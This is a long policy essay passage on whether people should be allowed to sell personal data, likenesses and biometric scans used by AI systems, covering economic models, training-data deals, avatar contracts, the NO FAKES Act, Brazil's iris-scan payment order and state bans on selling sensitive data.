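The economists Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026) reached a more favorable view of data sales in *Privacy for Sale*. In their model, a shop with no competitors sells a product and can then sell a record of the purchase to a third party, such as an advertiser. Each extra customer is worth her payment plus the value of her record, so the shop has a reason to lower its price and attract more customers. A ban on selling records removes that reason.

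A simple case of the model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that customers value the product at anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and that each loses up to $20 worth of privacy, depending on how heavily an advertiser uses their records. Under a ban, the shop charges $50 and half of the customers buy. If the shop may sell the records, it charges between $25 and $36, with the biggest discounts for the customers whose records are worth most, and 55% buy. Even after subtracting their loss of privacy, the people who would have bought under the ban are about $5 better off.

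This result depends on which customers mind the data use most. If the customers who value the product most also mind the data use most, as they might if advertisers use the records to overcharge them, the discount doesn't make up for their loss. They do better under a ban, while people who value the product less do better if data sales are legal. If the customers who value the product most mind the data use least, a well-run data market is at least as good as a ban for everyone.

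Dworczak and colleagues do not defend today's practice. In what they call data anarchy, a shop can't credibly promise to keep a record private, so it sells every record. Their "data market" needs a law that makes such promises enforceable, so that a shop can offer a cheap version with data sales and a more expensive private one. When the customers who value the product most also mind data use most, the market is better for everybody than a ban only if the private version costs no more than the product would under a ban. A regulator could test whether that condition holds.

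### Why the two models disagree

| Assumption | Acemoglu and colleagues | Dworczak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do one person's data reveal facts about others? | Yes, and this causes the harm | No |
| Where does the money go? | To the person, in a payment that shrinks as others sell | Into a lower price for a product |
| What is the loss of privacy? | The company predicts her traits better | A third party can reach her, even if it learns nothing new |
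| Can she protect herself by refusing? | Only partly | Yes, by not buying or by choosing a private version |
| How much competition is there? | One company, then two | One shop |

Both results are theoretical, and neither paper measures a real ban. They disagree mostly because they describe different situations, so which result applies to a given AI input depends mostly on which situation it resembles.

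A company learns almost nothing about Ben's voice from a replica of Ann's, so the model with no spillovers is probably closer, although the replica may still take work from other actors. Genetic data do have spillovers, because relatives share so much of their DNA. It is less clear which model fits data for training a face recognition system. Scans of a million paid volunteers don't reveal any particular stranger's face, but the finished system can recognise people who refused to take part. Neither model includes this harm, and banning payment would prevent it only if too few people gave their scans for free to train the system.

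### What AI companies pay for training data

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Market Design for AI* that AI companies have largely scraped the material in today's models from the internet without asking or paying, and that American courts have so far given mixed answers on whether this is legal. Kidneys differ in an important way, because nobody may take one without the owner's consent. If a company may lawfully copy a novel for free, a ban on selling the right to train on it would leave the copying legal and only stop the novelist from being paid.

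Companies do pay for material that they can't easily scrape, or that might bring a lawsuit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected reported terms, including these:

| Material | Reported price | Original creators' share |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins non-fiction books, to Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Half, to the author |
| Unpublished footage from video makers | $1 to $4 a minute | The makers are the sellers |
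| Independent music tracks | €0.30 to €2 a track | Artists receive a payment |
| Freepik's stock images | 2 to 4 cents an image | None |
| Reddit posts, to Google | About $60 million a year | None |
| News Corp's journalism, to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | None |
| *Le Monde*'s journalism | Undisclosed | A quarter of the revenue, to journalists |

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that only 7 of 24 major deals pay the original creators, but their own list marks eight deals as paying creators, nine as not paying them, and seven as partial, unclear or not applicable. News Corp's journalists also earn salaries for writing articles that their employer owns, so their position is quite different from that of Reddit's unpaid users.

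A larger count supports the same conclusion. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, found 73 publicly announced deals, of which only six mentioned any share for the people who made the material. Only one of those six had a known value, $2,500. Disclosed payments totaled $677.3 million, but 57 of the 73 deals gave no amount, and many more deals are presumably secret.

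The largest payment to authors came from a lawsuit. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had copied without permission. That is more than double the disclosed total that Jia and colleagues could find. The settlement resembles Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, under which the taker pays afterwards, except that the two sides negotiated the amount.

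Stronger rights may not get creators adequate pay. Dai and colleagues adapted the model of Acemoglu and colleagues to creative work and found that a dominant buyer would pay too little to encourage good work, even if every author could refuse to sell. The shortfall was worst for the most original authors, because the buyer prefers material typical of what everyone produces. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays the original ones more, though their proof assumes the intermediary knows how much each creator contributes. A flat ban on sales would also rule out this remedy.

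### Which lessons carry over

The evidence on sellers' regret probably applies to AI inputs that are sold permanently. People who sold kidneys in Chennai and Sargodha could not reverse the decision, and most advised others against it, whereas a plasma donor who regrets donating can stop. An actor who permanently sells a replica of his voice is more like the kidney seller. But much of the regret in South Asia came from poor health and unpaid debts, so the evidence is a better reason for time limits and cancellation rights than for predicting that most voice sellers will regret the sale.

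A ban on selling data such as face scans would push trade abroad more easily than a ban on selling kidneys. After India's ban, part of the kidney trade moved to Pakistan even though it needed surgeons, hospitals and flights, while selling face scans takes only an internet connection. Countries that refuse to pay plasma donors still import medicine made from paid plasma, and a country that banned paying for face scans could likewise end up importing recognition systems trained on scans bought elsewhere. But there are few big buyers, and OpenAI alone was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, so a state might be able to police purchases much as Israel policed a handful of insurers.

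The definition of payment will matter even more for data than it did for organs. American law had to exempt kidney swaps, and Ontario's plasma ban came to depend on who counted as an agent. People usually give up personal data in exchange for a free app or a discount, and the price in Acemoglu and colleagues' model includes such benefits. OpenAI paid News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's services. A ban limited to cash would miss most of this trade, while a ban on every benefit would also prohibit free email services that collect personal data.

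The EDPS made a related complaint that the EU's draft let people offer data as "counter-performance" without defining the term. It also pointed out that people who hand over data, unlike people who pay money, don't know what they are giving up. The EU's 2019 directive dropped the term but still gave rights against the supplier to people who hand over their data.

The strongest argument against the kidney ban does not apply to most AI sales. Defenders of payment can point to thousands of Americans who die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting for a kidney, and to patients who need plasma medicines. Nobody dies because they can't buy a cloned voice, so a mistaken ban on voice sales would do less harm, mainly by reducing the incomes of people who wanted to sell. Medical data are the exception. If a ban kept skin-cancer software from learning from enough patients, some people would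 be diagnosed late, and the government would have to weigh their lives against the privacy of the patients in the images.

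## Selling one's own face, voice or iris scan

In October 2024 Adam Coy, a 29-year-old actor and director in New York, sold a company called MCM a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. A few months later his partner's mother came across videos in which a digital copy of Coy claimed to be from the future and predicted disasters. His contract allowed this because it ruled out only pornography and uses connected with alcohol or tobacco.

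Coy and two other actors described such deals in AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025). All three agreed to sell their own likenesses, so a ban would override the choices of the people it was meant to help.

### What the avatar companies bought

The companies film each person for about half a day in front of a green screen while he reads from a teleprompter and acts out different emotions. Software turns the footage into an avatar, a digital replica that can deliver any script in many languages. Customers pick a face, a language and a tone of voice, and type in the words. Most of the videos promote products or services.

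| Actor | Payment | What the avatar did | Why nothing stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Coy, New York | $1,000 for one year | Claimed to come from the future and announced disasters | The contract barred only pornography, alcohol and tobacco |
| Connor Yeates, Britain | €4,600 for three years | Promoted Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup | The company's moderators missed the videos |
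| Simon Lee, South Korea | Not disclosed | Posed as a surgeon or gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne | The contract prevented him from having the videos removed |

These fees are good for half a day's work but poor for years of performances that the actor didn't choose. Yeates's comes to about €4 a day. Yeates's buyer, the British company Synthesia, blamed the lapse partly on a gap in its enforcement against propaganda and exaggerated claims, and said it had since introduced new procedures. Other platforms are laxer, and an AFP journalist got an avatar on one to say outrageous things.

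Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, told AFP that her clients hadn't fully understood what they were agreeing to. She warned against contracts that give a company worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable rights. Coy had expected to be turned into an animated character and found the realistic copy "surreal".

Three unhappy actors are too few to show how common regret is. AFP mentions scores of people who have had unpleasant surprises, but nobody has surveyed avatar actors as researchers surveyed kidney sellers. These three didn't object to being paid. Coy still called it "decent money for little work", and Lee said he would have been fine with a nice advertisement. An unpaid volunteer whose avatar was used to sell quack cures would have the same complaint as Lee, so these cases mostly support limits on what a buyer may do.

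### How American law turned a likeness into property

In 1953 two chewing-gum companies fought in a federal appeals court over photographs of baseball players. Haelan Laboratories had bought players' exclusive permission to use their pictures, and its rival Topps then signed up some of the same players. If the players had only a right to privacy, their permission was just a promise not to sue, which gave Haelan nothing to enforce against Topps. The court held that a player also had a "right of publicity", which he could grant to one company, and that company could then stop others from using his picture.

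Most states later adopted a right of publicity in some form. *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (Rothman, 2012) defines it as a claim against anyone who uses a person's name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity without permission, usually for commercial purposes. Courts and scholars have generally treated the right as freely transferable. J. Thomas McCarthy, author of the leading treatise, observed that nobody had ever seriously questioned its transferability. In a 1982 case about Martin Luther King's likeness, Georgia's Supreme Court held that a right of publicity "could hardly be called a 'right'" if it could not be transferred.

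The problem in Haelan is the best evidence for that position. A buyer will pay far more to use a face if it can keep competitors from using the same one. A record label may also spend more on making an unknown singer famous if it will own a share of the rights to the singer's image. And a seller has more to offer if she can transfer her right permanently. Calabresi and Melamed conceded that every ban on sale limits sellers in this way.

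But an exclusive licence already solves Haelan's problem, as long as the licence holder can sue. A ban on outright transfer would prevent permanent sales, and the cost of that is easy to overstate. Suppose a studio expects a replica to earn the same amount every year forever, and discounts future income at 8% a year. The first ten years then account for about 54% of the replica's value to the studio. A ten-year limit would cut the price by up to 46%, but the seller would get her right back and could license it again. She would gain if she had become famous in the meantime. A star whose fame is about to fade would lose, and so would anyone who needs all the money today.

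### Rothman's case against outright transfer

Jennifer Rothman argues that the usual view fails to distinguish the identity-holder, the person whose face it is, from the publicity-holder, whoever owns the right to exploit it. If the musician Prince had assigned his right to Warner Brothers, the label would have become the publicity-holder and could have stopped him from using his own identity commercially.

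Rothman's main example was American college sport. Athletes alleged that the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs it, made them sign broad releases of their names and likenesses as a condition of playing. If those releases had been full assignments, the association could have blocked a player's endorsements and kept him out of the National Football League, which requires its own rights from players. The association never claimed this power, but Rothman argued that the doctrine would have granted it.

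Children are more vulnerable because a parent can sign for them. In 1983 the actress Brooke Shields failed to stop a photographer from using pictures he had taken of her as a child. Rothman warns that a child whose parents assign her right can't reclaim it when she grows up.

If the right of publicity were ordinary property, creditors and divorcing spouses could take it too. Ronald Goldman's family had won a $33.5 million judgment against the former football star O. J. Simpson, who vowed never to pay, and they asked a California court to transfer his right of publicity to them. The judge refused in 2006, comparing the request to involuntary servitude. The family did get the copyright in Simpson's book through a similar motion.

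Courts therefore already treat a likeness differently from a copyright when the owner doesn't want to part with it, but that alone doesn't justify stopping an owner who does. Rothman also argues that nobody can really separate an identity from the person. Unlike someone who sells a house, someone who sells her face remains tied to it, and people will judge her by whatever the buyer makes it do.

She has since applied the argument to AI, in an interview with Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* Rothman addressed the objection that the law should let people sell their voices if they want to and are well paid. She answered that the law doesn't let people sell their votes or sell themselves into slavery, whatever the price. The comparison is too strong for Coy's one-year licence, but it fits a permanent transfer much better, because a singer would then need the owner's consent to release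 recordings of her own voice.

### The NO FAKES Act in committee

The federal bill follows Rothman on outright transfer but rejects much of her position on licences. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026. The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance.

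The bill would bar a person from assigning the right during her lifetime. She could still license all or part of it, exclusively if she wished, for up to ten years as an adult or five as a child.

The bill's limits on sale loosen when the singer dies. RightsTech's *A NO FAKES Act for Every Face in the Crowd?* explains that the right would last ten years after death, and its holders could renew it in five-year periods, up to seventy years in all, as long as they were using the voice or likeness commercially. The bar on assigning the right covers only her lifetime, so her heirs could sell it outright. A dead singer can't lose control of her career, but one of Rothman's complaints about the bill is that living performers may lose work to her replica.

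Rothman called the 2025 version much better than its predecessors but still thought it might do more harm than having no federal law. An authorised representative could sign a ten-year licence on a person's behalf, and the person would not have to approve particular uses during that time. It was also unclear whether a company had to stop using a replica when the licence ended. She also objected that even an approved replica could fool the audience into thinking the performance was real.

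The ban on assignment would not have helped any of the three actors. Coy and Yeates had granted licences lasting well under ten years, and Lee's difficulty was getting videos taken down. The requirement that a licence include a reasonably specific description of intended uses is more promising. A contract that lists only forbidden uses, as Coy's seems to have done, might fail it. But the requirement would change little if courts accept a phrase like "promotional and informational videos".

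Rothman's remedy, approval of each use, would have protected all three. It would also end the business as it now works, since customers expect to type a script and get a video in minutes. A right to have specific videos removed would burden the business much less, because the platform already controls the avatar. It couldn't remove every copy from social media, but Lee could have used it to demand removal of the tea videos.

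Most of the opposition is to the bill's removal procedure. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms. Under the bill, a person could demand that a platform remove a replica she hadn't authorised. Whoever posted it could object, and the platform would restore it unless she sued within 14 days. The bill exempts news, parody and criticism, but Rothman worries that politicians and police officers might call genuine recordings fake. Senator Mike Lee raised similar concerns but voted to advance the bill. These objections are serious, but they don't apply to the ban on assignment, which Congress could pass by itself.

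RightsTech questions whether Congress needs to create a property right, since it could punish deceptive replicas as fraud or identity theft. That would deal with impostors but would not help someone like Coy, who authorised his replica and whose problem was with the contract.

The bill would also leave Tennessee's assignable right in force, because it overrides only state laws made after 2 January 2025. A singer could permanently sign her Tennessee right over to a company and keep the federal one. She and the company might then each need the other's permission to make replicas. Rothman calls this kind of overlap an "identity thicket".

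The Senate had not scheduled a floor vote on the NO FAKES Act when its Judiciary Committee advanced the bill. In mid-July, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026) described the bill as moving to the full Senate. The House committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes the measure first.

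### New Mexico, mandatory lawyers and a British proposal

Several legislators have drafted versions of the same rules. The New Mexico Legislature's *Voice and Visual Likeness Rights Act* (2026) closely resembles the federal bill, often word for word, and clarifies some points that Rothman found unclear.

| Rule | Can she sell the right outright? | Limits on licences | After death |
|---|---|---|---|
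| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes | No limit on length | Passes to heirs or whoever bought it |
| NO FAKES Act | Not during her life | Ten years, or five for a minor with court approval | Ten years, renewable up to seventy |
| New Mexico's bill, as introduced | Not during her life | The same, and a minor's licence ends at 18 | Up to seventy years, ending early if nobody uses it |
| British digital twin proposal | Not addressed | Explicit consent, and none valid from a child under 13 | May exempt the dead |

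One provision of New Mexico's bill favours the buyer. After a licence ends, a company could keep using any video or recording it had made under the licence, on the same terms. A ten-year limit would therefore stop the company from making new performances but not from using the old ones. The bill would also exempt licences covered by a union contract, presumably because a union can bargain better than an individual. A licensee with the right to authorise uses could sue over unauthorised replicas, as Haelan wanted to. An exclusive licensee would have much of what an owner has for those ten years, and would be closer still to an owner if it could demand a renewal as a condition of more work.

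Other legislators want to make sure the seller gets advice. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) lists mandatory legal counsel for replica agreements among the new provisions in state bills. California and New York have had a weaker rule since January 2025. California won't enforce a clause that lets an employer use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person if the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. An employer can therefore comply without involving a lawyer by describing the uses specifically enough.

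A strict version would suit film contracts better than avatar deals. Two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour would cost $600 of Coy's $1,000. Unless the law made the buyer pay, many sellers would probably skip the advice or lose the deal. A standard contract, with a list of uses to accept or refuse, might work as well and cost less.

In Britain, the MP Chi Onwurah planned to introduce a bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, on 9 September 2026 to ban creating a digital twin of anyone without their explicit consent. Her definition goes well beyond faces and voices, to any computer model that simulates a person's appearance or thinking and has features such as their knowledge, personality or preferences. It could cover a profile that a social network builds from years of someone's clicks. She used the ten-minute rule, which lets backbench MPs make a short speech for a bill and rarely produces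 a law.

The proposal does not bar payment, so an actor could still sell her replica. But Onwurah would borrow the definition of consent in British data protection law, which requires it to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Brazil's law uses nearly the same words, and Brazil's regulator decided that a payment can stop consent from being free. A regulator could therefore interpret a rule that only requires consent as a ban on sale.

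### Brazil stops the payments and leaves the scans legal

Brazil's constitution forbids any trade in human organs, tissue or blood. In early 2025 its data protection authority, the ANPD, similarly barred one company from paying people for iris scans.

Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises with a device it calls an orb. Each person gets a World ID, a credential for proving online that they are human. The company began scanning people in São Paulo in late 2024 and rewarded them in its own cryptocurrency, Worldcoin. Bloomberg Línea's *How Much Is Your Iris Worth?* (2024) put the reward at about $122 that December. Prosecutors later gave a range of 300 to 700 reais, or a fifth to nearly half of Brazil's monthly minimum wage in 2025.

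The ANPD announced its order on 24 January 2025, and it took effect the next day, according to The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens*. The order suspended payment, in cryptocurrency or any other form, for any World ID created by scanning an iris in Brazil. People could still have their eyes scanned without being paid. The company replied that it complied with Brazilian law and that inaccurate reports had misinformed the regulator.

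Brazilian law requires consent to be free, informed and unequivocal, and the ANPD doubted that people's consent was free or informed. It reasoned that payment influences people more the poorer they are, so the offer could become their main or only reason to agree. It also found signs that many people didn't know the company was using their scans to create a global digital identity. Because iris scans are sensitive data and the harm might be irreversible, the ANPD acted before finishing its inquiry. Miola (2025), one of its directors, stresses in the opinion *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* that these conclusions were preliminary.

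The company spent the next six months looking for a form of reward that the ANPD would accept.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January | The ANPD orders the payments to stop |
| 27 January | The company appeals, which suspends the order |
| 10 February | The board rejects the appeal |
| 6 March | The company proposes to pay through a separate app and to stop relying on consent |
| 24 March | The board refuses and sets a daily fine for any breach |
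| 26 May | The company proposes to reward people for referring friends |
| 6 August | The board refuses again |

In March the company offered to stop its scanning staff from discussing the reward and to move the reward into an app that users would have to install themselves. Users would receive the tokens gradually as they used the service. Miola noted that people would still be paid for a scan, and that the board had ordered the company to end the payment, not to put a "layer of distance" between the payment and the scan.

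The company also wanted to change its legal ground for handling the data from consent to fraud prevention, where the quality of consent wouldn't matter. Miola pointed out that the scanning was the same and only the order was new. The company had admitted that consent protected people best.

Miola set the fine at 50,000 reais a day, up to a total of 50 million, and reserved the right to raise it. The fine was probably too low to deter a determined company. Prosecutors count more than 400,000 people scanned in São Paulo. If most were scanned in the roughly three months before payments stopped, the company was scanning over 4,000 people a day, and the fine would have added about 12 reais to a scan that already cost it several hundred.

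The referral scheme was harder to judge. A person would get nothing for her own scan, but after 24 hours she could send invitations, and she would receive Worldcoin if a friend accepted and had his iris scanned. The ANPD's technical staff thought this complied because it seemed to break the direct link between scan and reward. Sabbat (2025), in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, disagreed, and the other directors who voted joined him. Payment still depended entirely on collecting new irises, so he thought the change was only one of form.

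Sabbat was probably right. Only someone who had been scanned could send invitations, so getting scanned still gave people a chance to earn money. The scheme would also have given every participant a reason to press friends and relatives to sign up.

### Whether payment makes consent unfree

The ANPD's argument about freedom would rule out too much if applied generally. Money influences most decisions to work, and nobody thinks a cleaner's employment contract is void because she needs the wages. The regulator answers that the law sets a higher standard for sensitive data, and that the payment distracted people from the risks. Researchers could test the claim about distraction by asking paid and unpaid volunteers the same questions about what they had signed up for, but the ANPD relied on indications from its inquiry.

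The argument about information is stronger. Someone who doesn't know she is creating a global identity hasn't given informed consent, whether or not she is paid in Worldcoin. Miola welcomed the company's plan to put its websites in Portuguese. Better explanations would have answered the objection about consent, and the company could then have gone on scanning without paying.

Sabbat records that the company had stopped operating in Brazil by the time it proposed the referral scheme, even though the ANPD had banned neither the scans nor the use of the data. In its first appeal, the company had said it could stop paying for scans without risk to its operation if given about 45 days. Either it expected too few people to agree to unpaid scans, or it preferred to wait for a better ruling. Nobody has published a count of unpaid scans that would show which.

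A gift-only rule works for kidneys because people have a strong reason to give one, usually that a relative is sick. Few people have any reason to donate an iris scan to a company. Unless a World ID becomes useful enough that people want one without being paid, banning payment would have nearly the same effect as banning the scans.

### What the sellers said, and what happened next

Sellers, including those the ANPD meant to protect, gave mixed accounts. In Global Voices' *'I sold my iris; now what?'* (2025), a 51-year-old São Paulo woman named Débora described the scan as a chance to start investing in cryptocurrency. Her 26-year-old son Bruno, who also sold his, already had other digital wallets and didn't see what was taboo about it when banks and phones use face and iris recognition. Neither sounds desperate, but a bus terminal worker in Nairobi does. EPIC's *Paying for Iris Scans* quotes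 the worker from a 2023 report on the same company: "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy."

São Paulo's city council ran its own inquiry from May 2025. The state public defender Thomaz Tedesco told the committee that nobody who had been scanned had come to his office, according to Correio da Manhã's *CPI da Íris ouve defensor público do Estado de SP* (2026). People may have been content, or they may have had no way of noticing a harm, since misuse of an iris scan leaves no physical mark. The committee unanimously approved its final report on 7 April 2026, and Correio da Manhã's *CPI da Íris aprova relatório final e aponta irregularidades em coletas* (2026) reports that the committee found irregularities in the scanning.

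State prosecutors sued in July 2026, based on that report. According to *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (Albuquerque, 2026), they say the company concentrated its sites in poorer districts and near metro stations, and didn't explain that it would send data abroad. They also allege that it kept offering benefits inside its app after the ANPD's order. If so, the order was less effective than the company's withdrawal suggests. The prosecutors want a permanent ban on paying for iris scans, deletion of the data and at least 240 million reais in collective damages, which is about 600 reais for each person scanned and close to what the company paid each of them.

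Tools for Humanity denies keeping any biometric database of Brazilians. It says it splits the data into fragments and sends them to academic institutions abroad, and that nobody retains them after verification (Gonçalves 2026, *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*). This is hard to reconcile with the system's purpose, because a company that wants each person to have only one ID must keep something to compare new scans with. The court could order an expert examination to establish what the company keeps.

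### Judging the two sales together

Coy didn't know what his avatar would look like, and many people in São Paulo apparently didn't know what they were joining. But even an actor who reads his contract carefully can't foresee what thousands of customers will type, so he needs limits on use and the power to object later. A person having her eye scanned is dealing with one company, which could explain its few purposes in a minute.

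The evidence of need is mixed for both. Yeates was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed, and told *The Guardian* that he didn't have rich parents and needed the money. Coy thought he might have weighed the ethics more carefully if he had been more successful. Many actors and tenants would recognise these pressures, which are much milder than the bonded labour behind kidney sales in Pakistan. For people as poor as the Nairobi worker, Radin's double bind applies, since a ban removes the offer without reducing the need. A ban also treats Bruno, who wanted to invest, as if he were in the same position.

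Selling an iris scan is harder to undo than licensing an avatar. A person can't change an iris like a stolen password, so undoing the sale depends on whether the company actually deletes the data. Avatar contracts expire, and the platform can delete the avatar. The lasting harm comes from the finished videos, so New Mexico's clause on use after expiry matters more than the ten-year limit.

Outsiders bear more of the harm from avatars. Someone with acne or a weight problem who trusts Lee's surgeon may waste money or put off seeing a real doctor, and viewers in Burkina Faso may mistake paid propaganda for a foreigner's honest opinion. A ban on paying actors wouldn't protect these viewers, because a customer could have an invented face read the same script. Synthesia said in 2025 that real people were still more expressive than anything AI could generate, but that advantage is unlikely to last.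 Rules against deceptive advertising would cover avatars of both real and invented people.

Iris scans expose other people much less than most personal data do. Even identical twins have different iris patterns, so the correlation between people's data that Acemoglu and colleagues describe is close to zero here. The company behind World ID already advertises its use on services such as Reddit, Discord and Telegram, and other people could be harmed later if it becomes so common that websites start to require it. Someone who had refused to sell her scan might then have to give it up for free to keep her account, and a ban on payment would not prevent that.

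On these facts, the law should ban permanent transfers of actors' likenesses, require narrow licences and give actors a right to have videos removed, but leave payment legal. Suspending payment for iris scans was a reasonable precaution while the ANPD investigated, because a regulator can allow payments again later, but people can't change their irises if the scans are misused. The permanent ban the prosecutors want needs better evidence, either that paid volunteers understand the deal less well than unpaid ones or that the company can't be trusted to delete the data it collects. If the company can't be trusted to delete the data, that would be a reason to stop the free scans too.

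## Companies selling sensitive data about people

Adam Coy knew who had bought the rights to his face, though he misjudged what the buyer's customers would do with it. When an app's developer sells the record of a woman's visit to a clinic, she usually never hears about it. The argument that selling a kidney may be the seller's best option therefore barely applies to her. At most it applies indirectly, if selling the data keeps the app free and she prefers that to paying for it.

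### How the trade works

Data brokers collect records from apps, shops, car makers and public registers. They match the records by email address, phone number or advertising ID, a code that a phone's apps can read. Then they sell raw records, lists of people who share a trait, or scores.

Companies often share sensitive data only because they are paid to. The news site Motherboard reported in 2020 that a broker called X-Mode paid developers to put its tracking code in their apps. An app with 50,000 daily American users would earn $1,500 a month, or 3 cents per user. One of the apps gave Muslims their prayer times, and X-Mode's customers included contractors for the US military. Without the payment, the developer of a prayer app would have had little reason to share its users' movements.

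Buyers don't pay much for sensitive personal data. Researchers at Duke University reported in 2023 that they had bought records about American military personnel for as little as 12 cents each. The harm to the people identified can far exceed the price. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter, *The Pillar*, used commercial app data to link a senior American priest's phone to gay bars and a dating app, and he resigned.

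Brokers also supply AI systems that profile people. General Motors sold data on its customers' driving to companies whose reports insurers use in setting premiums. A model can also infer a sensitive fact from ordinary records, such as a person's religion from where her phone is on Friday afternoons. *Sensitive personal information* (2026), by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, gives other examples. In one, Nissan had said it could sell information about drivers' health diagnoses and sexual activity, although that doesn't prove it ever sold any.

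The data used to train AI models aren't always sold. In 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a set of measurements of about a million faces in photographs from the website Flickr, so that researchers could make face recognition less biased. IBM didn't ask the people in the photographs. Because it gave the data away, a ban on selling such data would not have stopped the release.

### Illinois forbids companies to profit from body data

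Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt in 2007, and its customers had reason to fear that whoever bought its assets would get their fingerprints. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act the following year. Under Section 15(c), a private company that holds a person's biometric data may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, iris and retina scans, and scans of the hand or face.

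Another part of the act lets a company disclose biometric data with the person's consent. Section 15(c) has no such exception, so a company may give away a woman's faceprint with her permission but may not sell it even if she agrees. The ban closely resembles the kidney rule, except that it restricts the company and not the woman. Unlike Brazil's iris order, it doesn't stop the company from paying her for the scan.

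People can sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any injury beyond the violation itself.

Much of the argument in court has been about the words "otherwise profit". Microsoft and Amazon had obtained IBM's face data, and two Illinois men whose photographs were in it claimed the companies had used it to improve their products. In 2021 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed the claims under section 15(c). He read "otherwise profit" in light of the words before it, and held that a company breaks the rule only if it gives someone else access to the biometric data and gets something of value in return. The same year, a federal judge in Chicago allowed a claim to proceed against Motorola Solutions, whose subsidiary sold police a service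 for searching mugshots by face. The faceprints were therefore part of the product.

The Seattle judge's reading is probably right, because a broader one could outlaw charging for any fingerprint check. But under the judge's reading, section 15(c) does not cover most AI training. A developer could train a model on a million faceprints, delete them and sell the model without breaking that section. A different section would still require the developer to get each person's written consent to collect the faceprints.

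Federal courts also require a concrete injury, even if a state statute allows people to sue without one. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the plaintiffs sued on behalf of people who had suffered no harm beyond the sale of their faceprints. The federal appeals court in Chicago sent the case back to state court because it read section 15(c) as a general rule about the seller's conduct, so a breach did not by itself injure each person in the database.

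### The Clearview settlements

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks, made a faceprint from each face, and sold police and companies a service that identifies a stranger from a picture. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in an Illinois court, mainly for taking faceprints without consent.

Clearview settled in May 2022, agreeing never to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed to deny access to police and other state and local bodies in Illinois for five years. It could still sell to the federal government and to police in other states.

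This is sale to approved buyers only. It protects people from stalkers and nosy employers, but not from the police, who are the approved buyers.

Clearview settled a separate class action, which included claims under section 15(c), by offering the class a 23% stake in the company because it couldn't afford to pay millions of people. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at the valuation the lawyers used. The class would collect if Clearview went public or was sold, or could instead take a share of its revenue. More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because the deal didn't require Clearview to change how it does business. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

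The people in the database therefore gain if Clearview sells more searches of their faces. Even a plaintiff who sued because she wanted no one to profit from her faceprint now has a share of the profit. The suit sought to enforce a ban on sale, but its outcome is closer to a liability rule.

### Maryland and the states that followed

Most state privacy laws let a company sell sensitive data if the person consents. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act bans these sales even with consent, and other states have since passed narrower bans.

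| State | What companies may not sell | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Sensitive data, including health, biometric, genetic and precise location data | Took effect in October 2025 and covers data handling from April 2026 |
| Oregon | Precise location, and personal data about under-16s | In force since January 2026 |
| Virginia | Precise location | In force since July 2026 |
| Connecticut | Precise location | Passed in 2026 |
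| New Jersey | Sensitive data | Passed in 2026 |

Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* lists Delaware among the states that banned or heavily restricted some sales of sensitive data in 2026. Consumer Reports, a product-testing charity that also campaigns on privacy, has published a model bill on location data for other states to copy.

Maryland also lets a company collect, process or share sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary for a product the person asked for, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. Without this limit, a company barred from selling its users' health records might train a profiling model on them and sell the predictions instead.

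The location bans in Oregon and Virginia cover only data that places someone within 1,750 feet, so a broker can comply by blurring each point just beyond that distance. A circle of that radius covers about a third of a square mile, which may hold thousands of people in central Portland but a single farmhouse in eastern Oregon. Blurring protects one visit fairly well but protects a month of movements poorly. A 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in time and place were enough to single out 95% of them, even though the records located users only to the nearest antenna.

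Enforcement of these bans has barely begun. Only the attorney general can bring a case under Maryland's act, and until April 2027 the office may give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Illinois lets private lawyers look for violations, which helps when the victims don't know that a sale took place.

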